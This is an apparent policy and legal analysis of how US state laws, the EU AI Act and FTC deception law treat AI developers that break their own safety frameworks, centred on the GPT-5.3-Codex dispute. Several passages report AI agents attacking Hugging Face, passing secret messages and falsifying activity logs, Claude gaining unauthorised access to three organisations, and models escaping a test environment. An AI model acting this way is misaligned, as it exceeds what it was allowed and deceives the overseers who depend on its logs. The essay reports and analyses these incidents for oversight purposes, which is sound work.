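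California's SB 53 had been in effect for less than six weeks when a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking it. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published that day, described this as the first launch the company was treating as High in cybersecurity. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's main hacking evaluations. It completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with eight for its predecessor. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out. Sam Altman, however, called it "our first model that hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

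The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put in place the misalignment safeguards that the Preparedness Framework requires at this level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging research or hiding what it can do.

OpenAI had anticipated the complaint in its system card, where it said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any internal deployment of a High model needed the safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant that they were necessary only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. A spokesperson told Fortune that the model had not demonstrated this ability in proxy tests, that internal experts agreed, and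 that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied with SB 53.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI (formerly Encode Justice), one of SB 53's sponsors, said OpenAI seemed to be blaming ambiguous criteria when it should have either updated its plan before the release or admitted that it had not followed it. After reading the documents, he wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The group also said that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

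The system card has evidence both for and against the model's autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also wrote that the network simulations suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks run by Irregular, an AI security company. A model might also persist at one kind of task without having the broader independence that OpenAI had in mind.

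California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has not said whether he investigated. In February his office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. He does not appear to have announced any penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex since. He later announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

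### Would OpenAI's reply hold up?

OpenAI's reply has to answer both the charge that it failed to comply with its framework and the charge that it made a false statement. Good faith is a defence only to the second. If the framework required the safeguards and OpenAI did not have them, it broke the law even if everyone at the company sincerely read the text differently. At most, their sincerity might reduce the penalty.

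A court would therefore have to decide what the framework meant. OpenAI relies on what it intended, but a company publishes a framework so that others can rely on the wording, and OpenAI explained its intention only on the day of the release. An outsider had already read the text much as the Midas Project did. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use among the consequences of reaching High in cybersecurity. But it added the word "probably", which slightly supports OpenAI's claim that the text is ambiguous.

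If a court accepted the stricter reading, OpenAI would have trouble showing that it met the requirement. It had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact. OpenAI concedes in the system card that such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to meet the requirements of a formal report on safeguards for internal use. By August, it had set up monitors across all agentic uses of its Astra model, including training and testing. These monitors could trigger a security team to interrupt dangerous activity.

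If the court accepted OpenAI's reading, the attorney general would have to prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI's lack of a good test would work in its favour. This is a serious weakness in enforcing a company's own rules. OpenAI made a safeguard depend on an ability it could not reliably measure, and an outsider would find that even harder.

If OpenAI's note changed its framework, SB 53 also required the company to publish the revised version and a justification within 30 days. It was still using the April 2025 text in September 2026, so it is more or less committed to saying that the note only clarified what the text already meant.

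The false-statement charge looks weaker. OpenAI's critics rely on facts that the company disclosed in the system card: the wording problem, the limits of its monitoring and the lack of a proper autonomy test. The spokesperson's confidence about compliance might have been mistaken, but it would fall within the exception if OpenAI's reading was honest and reasonable. To show that it wasn't, the attorney general would probably need internal evidence, such as messages showing that staff understood the safeguards to be mandatory.

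OpenAI's openness therefore protected it against one charge but provided much of the evidence for the other. The Midas Project has a reasonable, though probably not certain, case that OpenAI failed to comply.

### Why the Hugging Face attack was not reportable

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

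- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or tampering with or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour

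Jonathan Snow, a senior official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far short of a catastrophe. According to KQED, the attack also did not qualify because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

That second reason is open to question because the exclusion covers evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking skill. According to Mission Local, the agents left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs, which looks like deceiving OpenAI. The state could more plausibly argue that this deception did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, though that is also debatable because about 700 agents joined an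 attack on another company.

Apart from its reporting rule, SB 53 required OpenAI to comply with its own framework during the tests, and an incident can violate the framework without being reportable. The public might not have learned anything from a report anyway, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them.

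What the public knows depended largely on OpenAI's cooperation. METR and Redwood Research could examine 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregularities in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded, both of which a compliance investigation would need to cover. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

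### Proposals to close the gap

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law it had once lobbied against. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

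The proposal would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but its narrow definition would exclude a model that tampered only with its developer's own systems. The extra security requirements might help in that case. The proposal also doesn't address vague frameworks, so a developer could monitor every training run and still decide for itself which risks were "acceptable".

Calvin welcomed the request because policymakers are often surprised that a model can be dangerous before release, but he called OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 "a little funny". Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, saw a possible commercial motive. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, that new monitoring and security costs could create a "moat" against smaller competitors, though he thought the protections might also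 be necessary. His objection is weaker if the new duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue.

OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session. The governor had until 30 September to sign bills, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), and the proposed changes to SB 53 do not appear to have become law by then. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules that revive parts of SB 1047, LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports. He also signed SB 813, which sets up a system for independent assessments of AI safety risks, according to Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*. Independent assessors could eventually provide some of the outside judgment that SB 53 lost when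 legislators dropped its audits.

### Does the law reward vagueness?

A company can reduce its risk under SB 53 by promising less. If a large developer's framework set a deadline for evaluations and the company missed it by three days, as Anthropic did in 2024, the delay could be a violation. A rival that promised only "regular" evaluations could run them three weeks late without violating its framework. In February, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project called SB 53's floor low. He said a company adopts a safety plan of its choice, changes it as needed, and must simply not violate it or lie about it.

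The rules on false statements might also encourage companies to say less, since an executive who never discusses catastrophic risk in public cannot mislead anyone about it. The good-faith exception is meant to reduce this incentive, and it protects honest estimates that turn out to be wrong. But a cautious lawyer might still advise silence, because the company would have to defend its statement as reasonable after something had gone wrong.

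A large developer's framework does not comply with SB 53 if it omits any of the ten required subjects. The developer may word the framework vaguely, for example by promising only to keep risks "acceptable", but when it releases a model, its transparency report must describe what it did for that model and summarise the tests it ran and their results. The attorney general can check these factual statements against the company's records.

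The attorney general needs a reason to investigate, and SB 53's whistleblower provisions could supply one. They protect employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee in such a role who has reasonable cause to believe the developer has breached SB 53, including by failing to follow its framework, can tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and, in most cases, share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

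SB 53's protection against retaliation is fairly strong for the employees it covers. Once an employee shows that their disclosure probably contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. But the law covers a small group, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility. An engineer outside the safety team who noticed a missing safeguard would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. SB 53's own protections also exclude contractors.

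On balance, SB 53 probably encourages companies to word their safety commitments loosely, especially about standards and decision-makers. Its disclosure rules make it harder for them to be equally loose about what they did. The safety staff who had to apply a commitment are best placed to expose a self-serving reading of it. If they had treated a safeguard as mandatory until the week of a release, the company would find it much harder to persuade a court that its looser reading was reasonable.

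## How do New York, Illinois and the European Union treat a company that departs from its framework?

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely follow SB 53. Both require a large frontier developer to comply with its own safety framework, and both let the attorney general seek a penalty if it does not. The European Union's AI Act instead requires companies that offer the most capable models in Europe to assess and reduce the risks, whatever their own frameworks promise. They therefore cannot reduce their duty by writing a vaguer framework.

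New York's law will take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's will take effect the same day, but its framework and audit duties will start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The European Commission has been able to fine model developers under the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

| | New York | Illinois | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
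| What must the company write down? | "In detail", how it handles ten subjects | How it approaches the same ten subjects | Under the voluntary Code of Practice, a framework for managing systemic risk; otherwise, proof that it complies by other means |
| Must it assign responsibility? | No, but it must describe its internal governance | No, but auditors must assess whether senior staff have responsibility and power | Yes under the Code, to particular bodies and roles |
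| Is departing from the framework a violation? | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Not in itself, but it can help to prove a breach of the Act |
| Does the law cover false statements? | Yes, unless they were honest and reasonable | Yes, with the same exception | It covers misleading answers to the Commission, not statements to the public |
| Who enforces it? | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
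| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### New York asks for detail

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The amending bill, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original text with one that mostly matches California's law.

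California's SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, while New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. New York's attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish a compliant document, so a company could break the law just by being too vague. xAI's two-sentence governance section may be enough for California but looks vulnerable in New York. However, New York's requirement is about how fully a company describes its process, not how strict the process is, so xAI could probably satisfy it by describing at length how its chief executive decides which risks are "acceptable".

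New York does not require a company to say who approves a release. A large developer must give the state three contacts for official inquiries, but the state leaves them off its public list of developers. The office that will administer the Act, part of the Department of Financial Services, can make further rules and consider extra publication requirements. It could perhaps make companies disclose how they approve releases, though the Act does not require it to.

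Because repeat violations carry a higher penalty, how a court counts violations matters more than it does in California. Suppose again that a developer releases a model without a promised safeguard and adds it 100 days later. If a court treated each day as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $298 million, compared with $100 million under SB 53. If it treated the release as a single first violation, the maximum would be $1 million in either state.

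New York's Act creates no right for private citizens to sue over violations, but it does not affect their existing legal remedies. A consumer case over a company's departure from its framework would probably be harder for a customer to bring there than in California.

New York and Illinois will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. But both states define such incidents almost exactly as California does, so developers would probably not have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face in any of the three.

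### Illinois brings in auditors

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the law's annual independent audit as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalties are the same as in New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

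Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, keeps California's looser word "approaches" in describing what a framework must contain. Its ban on false statements has no delayed start date, so it appears to apply from 2027, a year before the Act requires companies to have a framework.

From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require security measures such as a ban on copying.

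The auditor's report must state whether the company has "substantially complied" with the Act's main section. That section contains both the duty to follow the framework and the ban on false statements, so the auditor should also check what the company has told the public about its compliance. The report must explain any material deviation and the reasons for it. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" to carry out the requirements.

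Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a move from documenting risk management to demonstrating that it works as intended. That is true of the procedures, but SB 315 does not require the auditor to assess whether the company's thresholds are safe.

### What can an auditor find if nobody is named?

xAI's framework makes release depend on "acceptable" risk and names no decision-maker. An auditor reviewing such a framework could use meeting records, messages and interviews to work out who approved each release, what test results that person had seen, and whether anyone else had the power to object. A claimant would normally have to sue to get the same information.

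The auditor might also find that the company released a model with no record of anyone concluding that its risks were acceptable. In that case the company did not follow even its own loose rule, and the finding would be strong because it doesn't depend on what "acceptable" means. If somebody did make that judgment, however, the auditor has no outside standard for calling it wrong.

SB 315 does not expressly require a company to put anyone in charge, so failing to do so does not automatically violate the Act. But the auditor would have to address the gap when assessing internal controls, and the company would have to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report and a summary within 30 days of receiving it. A board that read such a criticism and did nothing would find it hard to claim later that it did not know about the problem.

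An audit could also help settle disputes over interpretation. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, OpenAI maintained that its misalignment safeguards had always been required only for models with long-range autonomy. An auditor could have checked whether staff had treated them that way before the release. However, the company chooses its auditor, and the words "substantially" and "material" would still give a friendly one some room to excuse a departure.

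The state may see less than the auditor does, because no state body has an explicit right to unredacted reports (DLA Piper, 2026). But SB 315 exempts any unredacted copy the attorney general holds from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected the office to obtain some, perhaps through an investigation. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but the name of the executive who approved a release seems unlikely to qualify as either.

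Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that Illinois legislators clarified auditors' qualifications and the content of audits in response to concerns from Anthropic and others. Legislators also postponed the start of the audits from 2027 to 2028, which is too late to help with the disputes of 2026.

### Europe's duties and its Code of Practice

The AI Act's strictest rules for model developers apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The Commission told Soares that these risks include loss of control (*Europe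 Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

These duties are general, so the Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to help companies meet them. Signatories to its Safety and Security chapter commit to writing a safety framework, following it, and giving the AI Office an unredacted copy. They also have to define when a systemic risk is acceptable and justify their criteria. A company still chooses the criteria, but unlike in California, it has to defend them to a regulator that can test them against the Act.

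The chapter's commitment on allocating responsibility does the most to address the other gap, the missing decision-maker. A signatory must assign four tasks: overseeing how the company handles systemic risk, managing that risk, supporting and monitoring the work, and checking independently that it is adequate. The Code also describes an arrangement presumed to be sufficient, in which a board committee or independent body does the overseeing and the executives who run research or products manage the risks their work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them and must not also run those activities. Internal or external auditors do the checking.

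This would make it much harder for a company to claim that nobody in particular was responsible. It also separates the people who want to release a model from the people who monitor the danger. That separation is weak at OpenAI, where the chief executive or a delegate has the final say. However, the Code does not give the monitoring executive a veto or require the company to publish anyone's name. The AI Act also does not make these executives personally liable for failures, unlike some banking rules for senior managers.

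OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. The reference to "internal governance structures" in xAI's published document falls well short of assigning the four tasks that the chapter calls for, though xAI may have given the AI Office a fuller document.

A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act, while a company that hasn't signed must show this in some other adequate way. If a signatory ignores its framework, the Commission still has to prove a breach of the Act before it can fine the company, because the Code is not a separate law. But the company loses its easiest defence, and the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

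### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also have a model withdrawn or recalled. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, which is 600 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. A fine that large could plausibly change what a leading developer does.

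The Commission has to find the violation first, and its resources are modest. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but not enough political backing, money or expertise.

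Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab raised another difficulty with Soares. If the Commission restricts a model, the provider can say it has shut that model down and moved to another. Pandit suggested checking whether companies are keeping their commitments under the Code, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

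The European Commission is examining two sets of incidents from the summer of 2026: OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, and tests in which Anthropic's Claude reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies first handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

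The Commission has sent similar requests for information to other leading developers, and these requests are not accusations. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has said they cover security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions include whether companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of. A company can be fined just for giving a misleading answer.

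The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing both companies' replies, but that Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to begin in December or January.

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which gives OpenAI and Anthropic a serious defence. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around placing things on the market. He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. The defence is strongest for the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had no plans to release it.

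The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the main training run. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research. That reading fits a law meant to prevent loss of control, because a model can escape before anyone sells it. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, which arguably describes an incident involving Hugging Face, an actual company. But OpenAI could reply that it had planned a test in a closed environment, and that an accident does not turn it into a real-world test.

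The Commission may have an easier case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part. If OpenAI had already put Sol on the European market, its duty to manage the model's risks applied even if the copy involved was running in a test. The timing could complicate any fine, because the duties have applied since August 2025 but the Commission gained the power to punish a breach shortly after the attack in July 2026.

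In May, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares writes that the European Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file an incident report that the AI Act required. If that is right, the Act's reporting duty covers testing accidents that fall outside California's definition of a critical safety incident.

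### Has Congress overridden the state laws?

No federal law has displaced the three states' frontier AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws they consider too burdensome. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) names the New York and California laws as possible prime targets. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Levy's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that six months after the order, states were passing more AI laws while Congress had stalled.

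In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, it would have created federal rules on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent verification organisations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The two then introduced a bill on federal oversight of frontier AI, which went to House committees on 23 July and was still pending in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

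Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. A duty of care would be a considerable change because a court could ask whether a company had behaved reasonably, and the company could not defend itself merely by showing that it had followed a weak framework.

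Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections, though they think the elections could still lead to a federal standard. Developers therefore have to prepare for New York's law as it stands. If Congress does override the states, whether companies are exempt only from state laws written for AI or also from older ones against deceiving customers will depend on the wording of the federal law.

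## When is a broken safety promise a deceptive trade practice?

A broken safety promise is a deceptive trade practice if it was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. The American laws against deception are decades older than SB 53 and apply to companies of every size. Under these laws, a company can be liable for an ambiguous promise if reasonable customers understood it in a sense that was false, even if the company meant something else.

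### The federal test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. In a policy statement that it still applies, the FTC (1983) said that a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or how they use it. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It also does not have to prove that consumers were actually injured (Fair, 2019).

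If reasonable consumers could read a claim in two ways and one reading is false, the seller is liable for the false one, even if it misleads only a significant minority. This rule would weaken OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex, because the company's intended meaning would count for little if many reasonable readers thought the safeguards covered every model at the High level. OpenAI would probably reply that the people who read its framework so closely were not its customers.

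A company can also deceive by omission, but only if the omission makes its other statements misleading or leaves consumers with a false expectation. A developer does not deceive anyone just by failing to say who approves its releases, but it risks a deception claim if it advertises "independent review" without mentioning that the chief executive can overrule the reviewers.

The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material. A company can try to rebut the presumption, perhaps with a survey showing that people choose chatbots on price and ability. It could also point out that the older safety cases concern danger to the buyer, such as a tyre that might fail, while a skipped bioweapons test endangers the public and leaves the chatbot working as before. But the FTC does not ask whether consumers' preferences are objectively justified. If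 enough customers would rather not pay a careless developer, a false claim about care can be material.

### Broken later, or false from the start?

Under the ordinary law of fraud, a company that broke a promise it intended to keep usually has a good defence, because the claimant has to show that the company never meant to perform. Section 5 is broader. The FTC counts failure to perform promised services as a deceptive practice, and one of its examples is Jay Norris, a mail-order seller that did not consistently meet its guarantee of "immediate and prompt" delivery. Some of the wording in safety frameworks is about as precise as that guarantee.

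The comparison is limited because a developer that promises to test for bioweapons risk does not owe the test to any particular subscriber, whereas Jay Norris owed delivery to the people who had paid for it. The FTC would have an easier case if the developer continued to advertise the promise after it stopped testing, because each repetition would be a false statement about its current practice. Internal messages showing that executives never intended to run the test would make the case easier still.

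### State laws and California's three branches

Every state has its own law against deceptive business practices, and many resemble section 5. California's UCL is one of the broadest, since a claimant needs to prove only that a practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent.

A customer might try to use the unlawful branch over a breach of SB 53. The fraudulent branch covers practices likely to deceive the public. *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* (2025) includes, among its examples of possible violations, claiming without basis that an AI system "meets industry or other standards". A developer that wrongly told customers it had followed its own framework would be making a rather similar claim.

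A claimant can argue that a practice is unfair because it does more harm than good or offends public policy. This argument does not require a promise, so a company cannot avoid such a claim by promising less. But a judge would have to weigh a model's usefulness against its dangers, which is difficult if the developer skipped a test and nothing went wrong.

The state can collect up to $2,500 for each violation of the UCL, and a court can count every misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. A developer that repeated a false safety claim on hundreds of thousands of sign-up pages could therefore owe far more under the UCL than the $1 million penalty in SB 53.

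### How privacy policies became enforceable

Regulators have already made one kind of voluntary corporate document, the privacy policy, close to binding. Websites began posting privacy policies in the 1990s, though in most cases no federal law required them to. The FTC treated the policies as claims to consumers and brought cases when companies did not follow them.

Toysmart, an online toy shop, had promised never to share customers' personal information with third parties. It failed in 2000 and put its customer list up for sale. The FTC sued, and in a settlement Toysmart agreed to sell the list only as part of the whole business, to a buyer that would honour the policy. Eventually a Disney company paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. Toysmart may well have meant to keep its promise when it made it, and the FTC did not need to show otherwise.

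The drug maker Eli Lilly had made a looser promise, telling users of its Prozac website that it respected their privacy and had security measures in place. In 2001 an employee emailed 669 subscribers to a medication reminder service, with every address visible to all of them. The FTC argued that the website implied Lilly was taking appropriate steps to protect people's information, and that Lilly had not trained or supervised the employee properly. Lilly paid no fine, but the 2002 settlement required it to set up a security programme, put particular staff in charge of it and review it every year.

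That case is more useful for AI. The FTC read a general assurance as a factual claim that reasonable precautions existed, then compared the claim with what the company was doing. It could treat a developer's promise to keep risks "acceptable" the same way, arguing that the word implies somebody competent assesses them.

Facebook's case shows how the penalties can grow. The FTC alleged that the company had told users they could keep information private, then repeatedly made it public or let others see it. Under a settlement that became final in 2012, Facebook had to build a privacy programme and submit to outside audits for 20 years. In 2019, accused of violating the settlement order, it agreed to pay $5 billion. It also had to create a privacy committee on its board and have Mark Zuckerberg personally certify compliance, so the FTC was in effect prescribing how Facebook made decisions about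 privacy.

All three companies settled, so no court decided whether the FTC's reading of their promises was right. Privacy promises are also an easier case, because they protect the people who read them. Even so, the FTC has used this method for over 25 years, and an AI developer would be unwise to assume that a voluntary document has no legal effect.

### The developer's defences

Puffery is the most obvious defence for a loosely worded promise. The FTC generally ignores exaggerations that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, and it rarely brings advertising cases over honest opinions. A developer could argue that "we are committed to safety" is a boast no sensible buyer relies on, and would often be right. The defence is weaker if the claim sounds factual in context. Firestone once advertised "The Safe Tire", and a survey found that about 15% of people took this to mean its tyres were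 free of defects. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's order against the company in 1973.

A developer could also argue that it wrote its framework for experts. The FTC judges a statement by its effect on the intended audience, so it assesses a drug advertisement aimed at doctors in light of what doctors know. Policy researchers know that "sufficiently minimize" leaves room for judgement, and few subscribers have opened the Preparedness Framework. This is probably the best defence against a case based on the framework alone, but it is weaker when the company cites the framework in product announcements or sends it to business customers deciding which model to buy.

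Lack of reliance is a strong defence against private claimants, who usually have to show that the statement affected their own decision, but not against the FTC. Free Press (2026), an advocacy group, notes that the agency need not show that a claim deceived any particular consumer, though it must still prove that the claim was material and likely to mislead reasonable consumers.

Developers also reserve the right to revise their frameworks. If a company says so prominently, a reasonable customer cannot expect a promise to last forever. But the company still has to keep the promise while it is in force, and the FTC has limited what a revision can do. In 2004 it accused Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products, of renting out customers' data after promising not to, and of then changing its policy to cover data it had already collected. Gateway settled and gave up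 the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. A similar problem could arise under SB 53, because it gives a developer 30 days to publish a change to its framework, and someone who subscribes in the meantime may be relying on a safeguard the company has already dropped.

### Free speech and *Kasky v. Nike*

The First Amendment strongly protects statements about public issues, including many false ones. Commercial speech, broadly speech that promotes a sale, gets less protection, and misleading commercial speech gets none. A developer could argue that its writing about catastrophic risk belongs to a public debate about technology and has little to do with selling subscriptions.

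Nike made much the same argument after critics accused its suppliers of running sweatshops in Asia. It defended the workers' pay and treatment in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued under the UCL, alleging that some of these statements were false.

In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories were commercial speech. The court reasoned that Nike was a business, that its audience included customers and people likely to influence them, and that it was making factual claims about its own operations to promote sales. The court did not decide whether the claims were false. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without ruling on the issue, and Nike settled by giving $1.5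 million to a labour monitoring group.

On this reasoning, a developer's statement that it tests every model before release would probably be commercial speech in California if it appeared in material meant to reassure customers, but an essay by its chief executive on whether governments should slow AI down probably would not. A safety framework falls in between. It describes the company's own operations, as Nike's letters did, but the company could say that since January it has published the document because SB 53 requires it, not to promote sales. That argument is stronger for a document that only meets the legal requirement than for a voluntary one that the company links to in its launch announcements.

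The FTC (2016) limited its policy statement on advertising to commercial speech, which it identifies with its own test, using factors from a case against the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. Reynolds had paid newspapers to run an editorial-style piece on smoking and heart disease, and in 1988 the commission refused to treat the piece as automatically protected.

The dissenting judges in *Kasky* raised the serious objection that companies might decide to say nothing, since Nike could be sued for its reply while its critics could get facts wrong with little risk. Silence would be especially harmful in AI, where the public depends heavily on what developers choose to disclose. But protecting false statements would make those disclosures less useful.

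### Three statements, one test

OpenAI's public statements range from the numerical to the very general, and the most precise one does not necessarily make the best consumer case.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. It pledged "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date" to the problem over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. By then both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

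A 20% pledge is not puffery, but checking whether OpenAI kept it is harder than it looks. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, it owed 20 units over four years, or five a year on average, however much it bought later. An even schedule would have meant a little over four units by the time the Superalignment team closed. OpenAI could say that it always planned to use most of the computing power later, since the four years run until July 2027. It could also count other teams' alignment work, because it pledged the computing power to the alignment problem and not to one team.

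The claim is weaker still on materiality. OpenAI made the pledge in a post recruiting researchers, and few people are likely to have bought ChatGPT because of it. A researcher who turned down another job might have a better case than a subscriber, but would probably have to sue for fraud. The FTC's best evidence would be proof that OpenAI had no plan to provide the computing power when it announced the pledge, together with sales material that repeated the pledge.

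The second statement is the Preparedness Framework's promise to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The promise is conditional, so continued work on lower-rated models does not alone make it false. OpenAI's partial pause of Astra is a closer case. If reasonable readers took "halt" to mean stopping everything, the two-meanings rule would help the FTC. But OpenAI paused before it had confirmed the rating, when the promise arguably did not yet apply.

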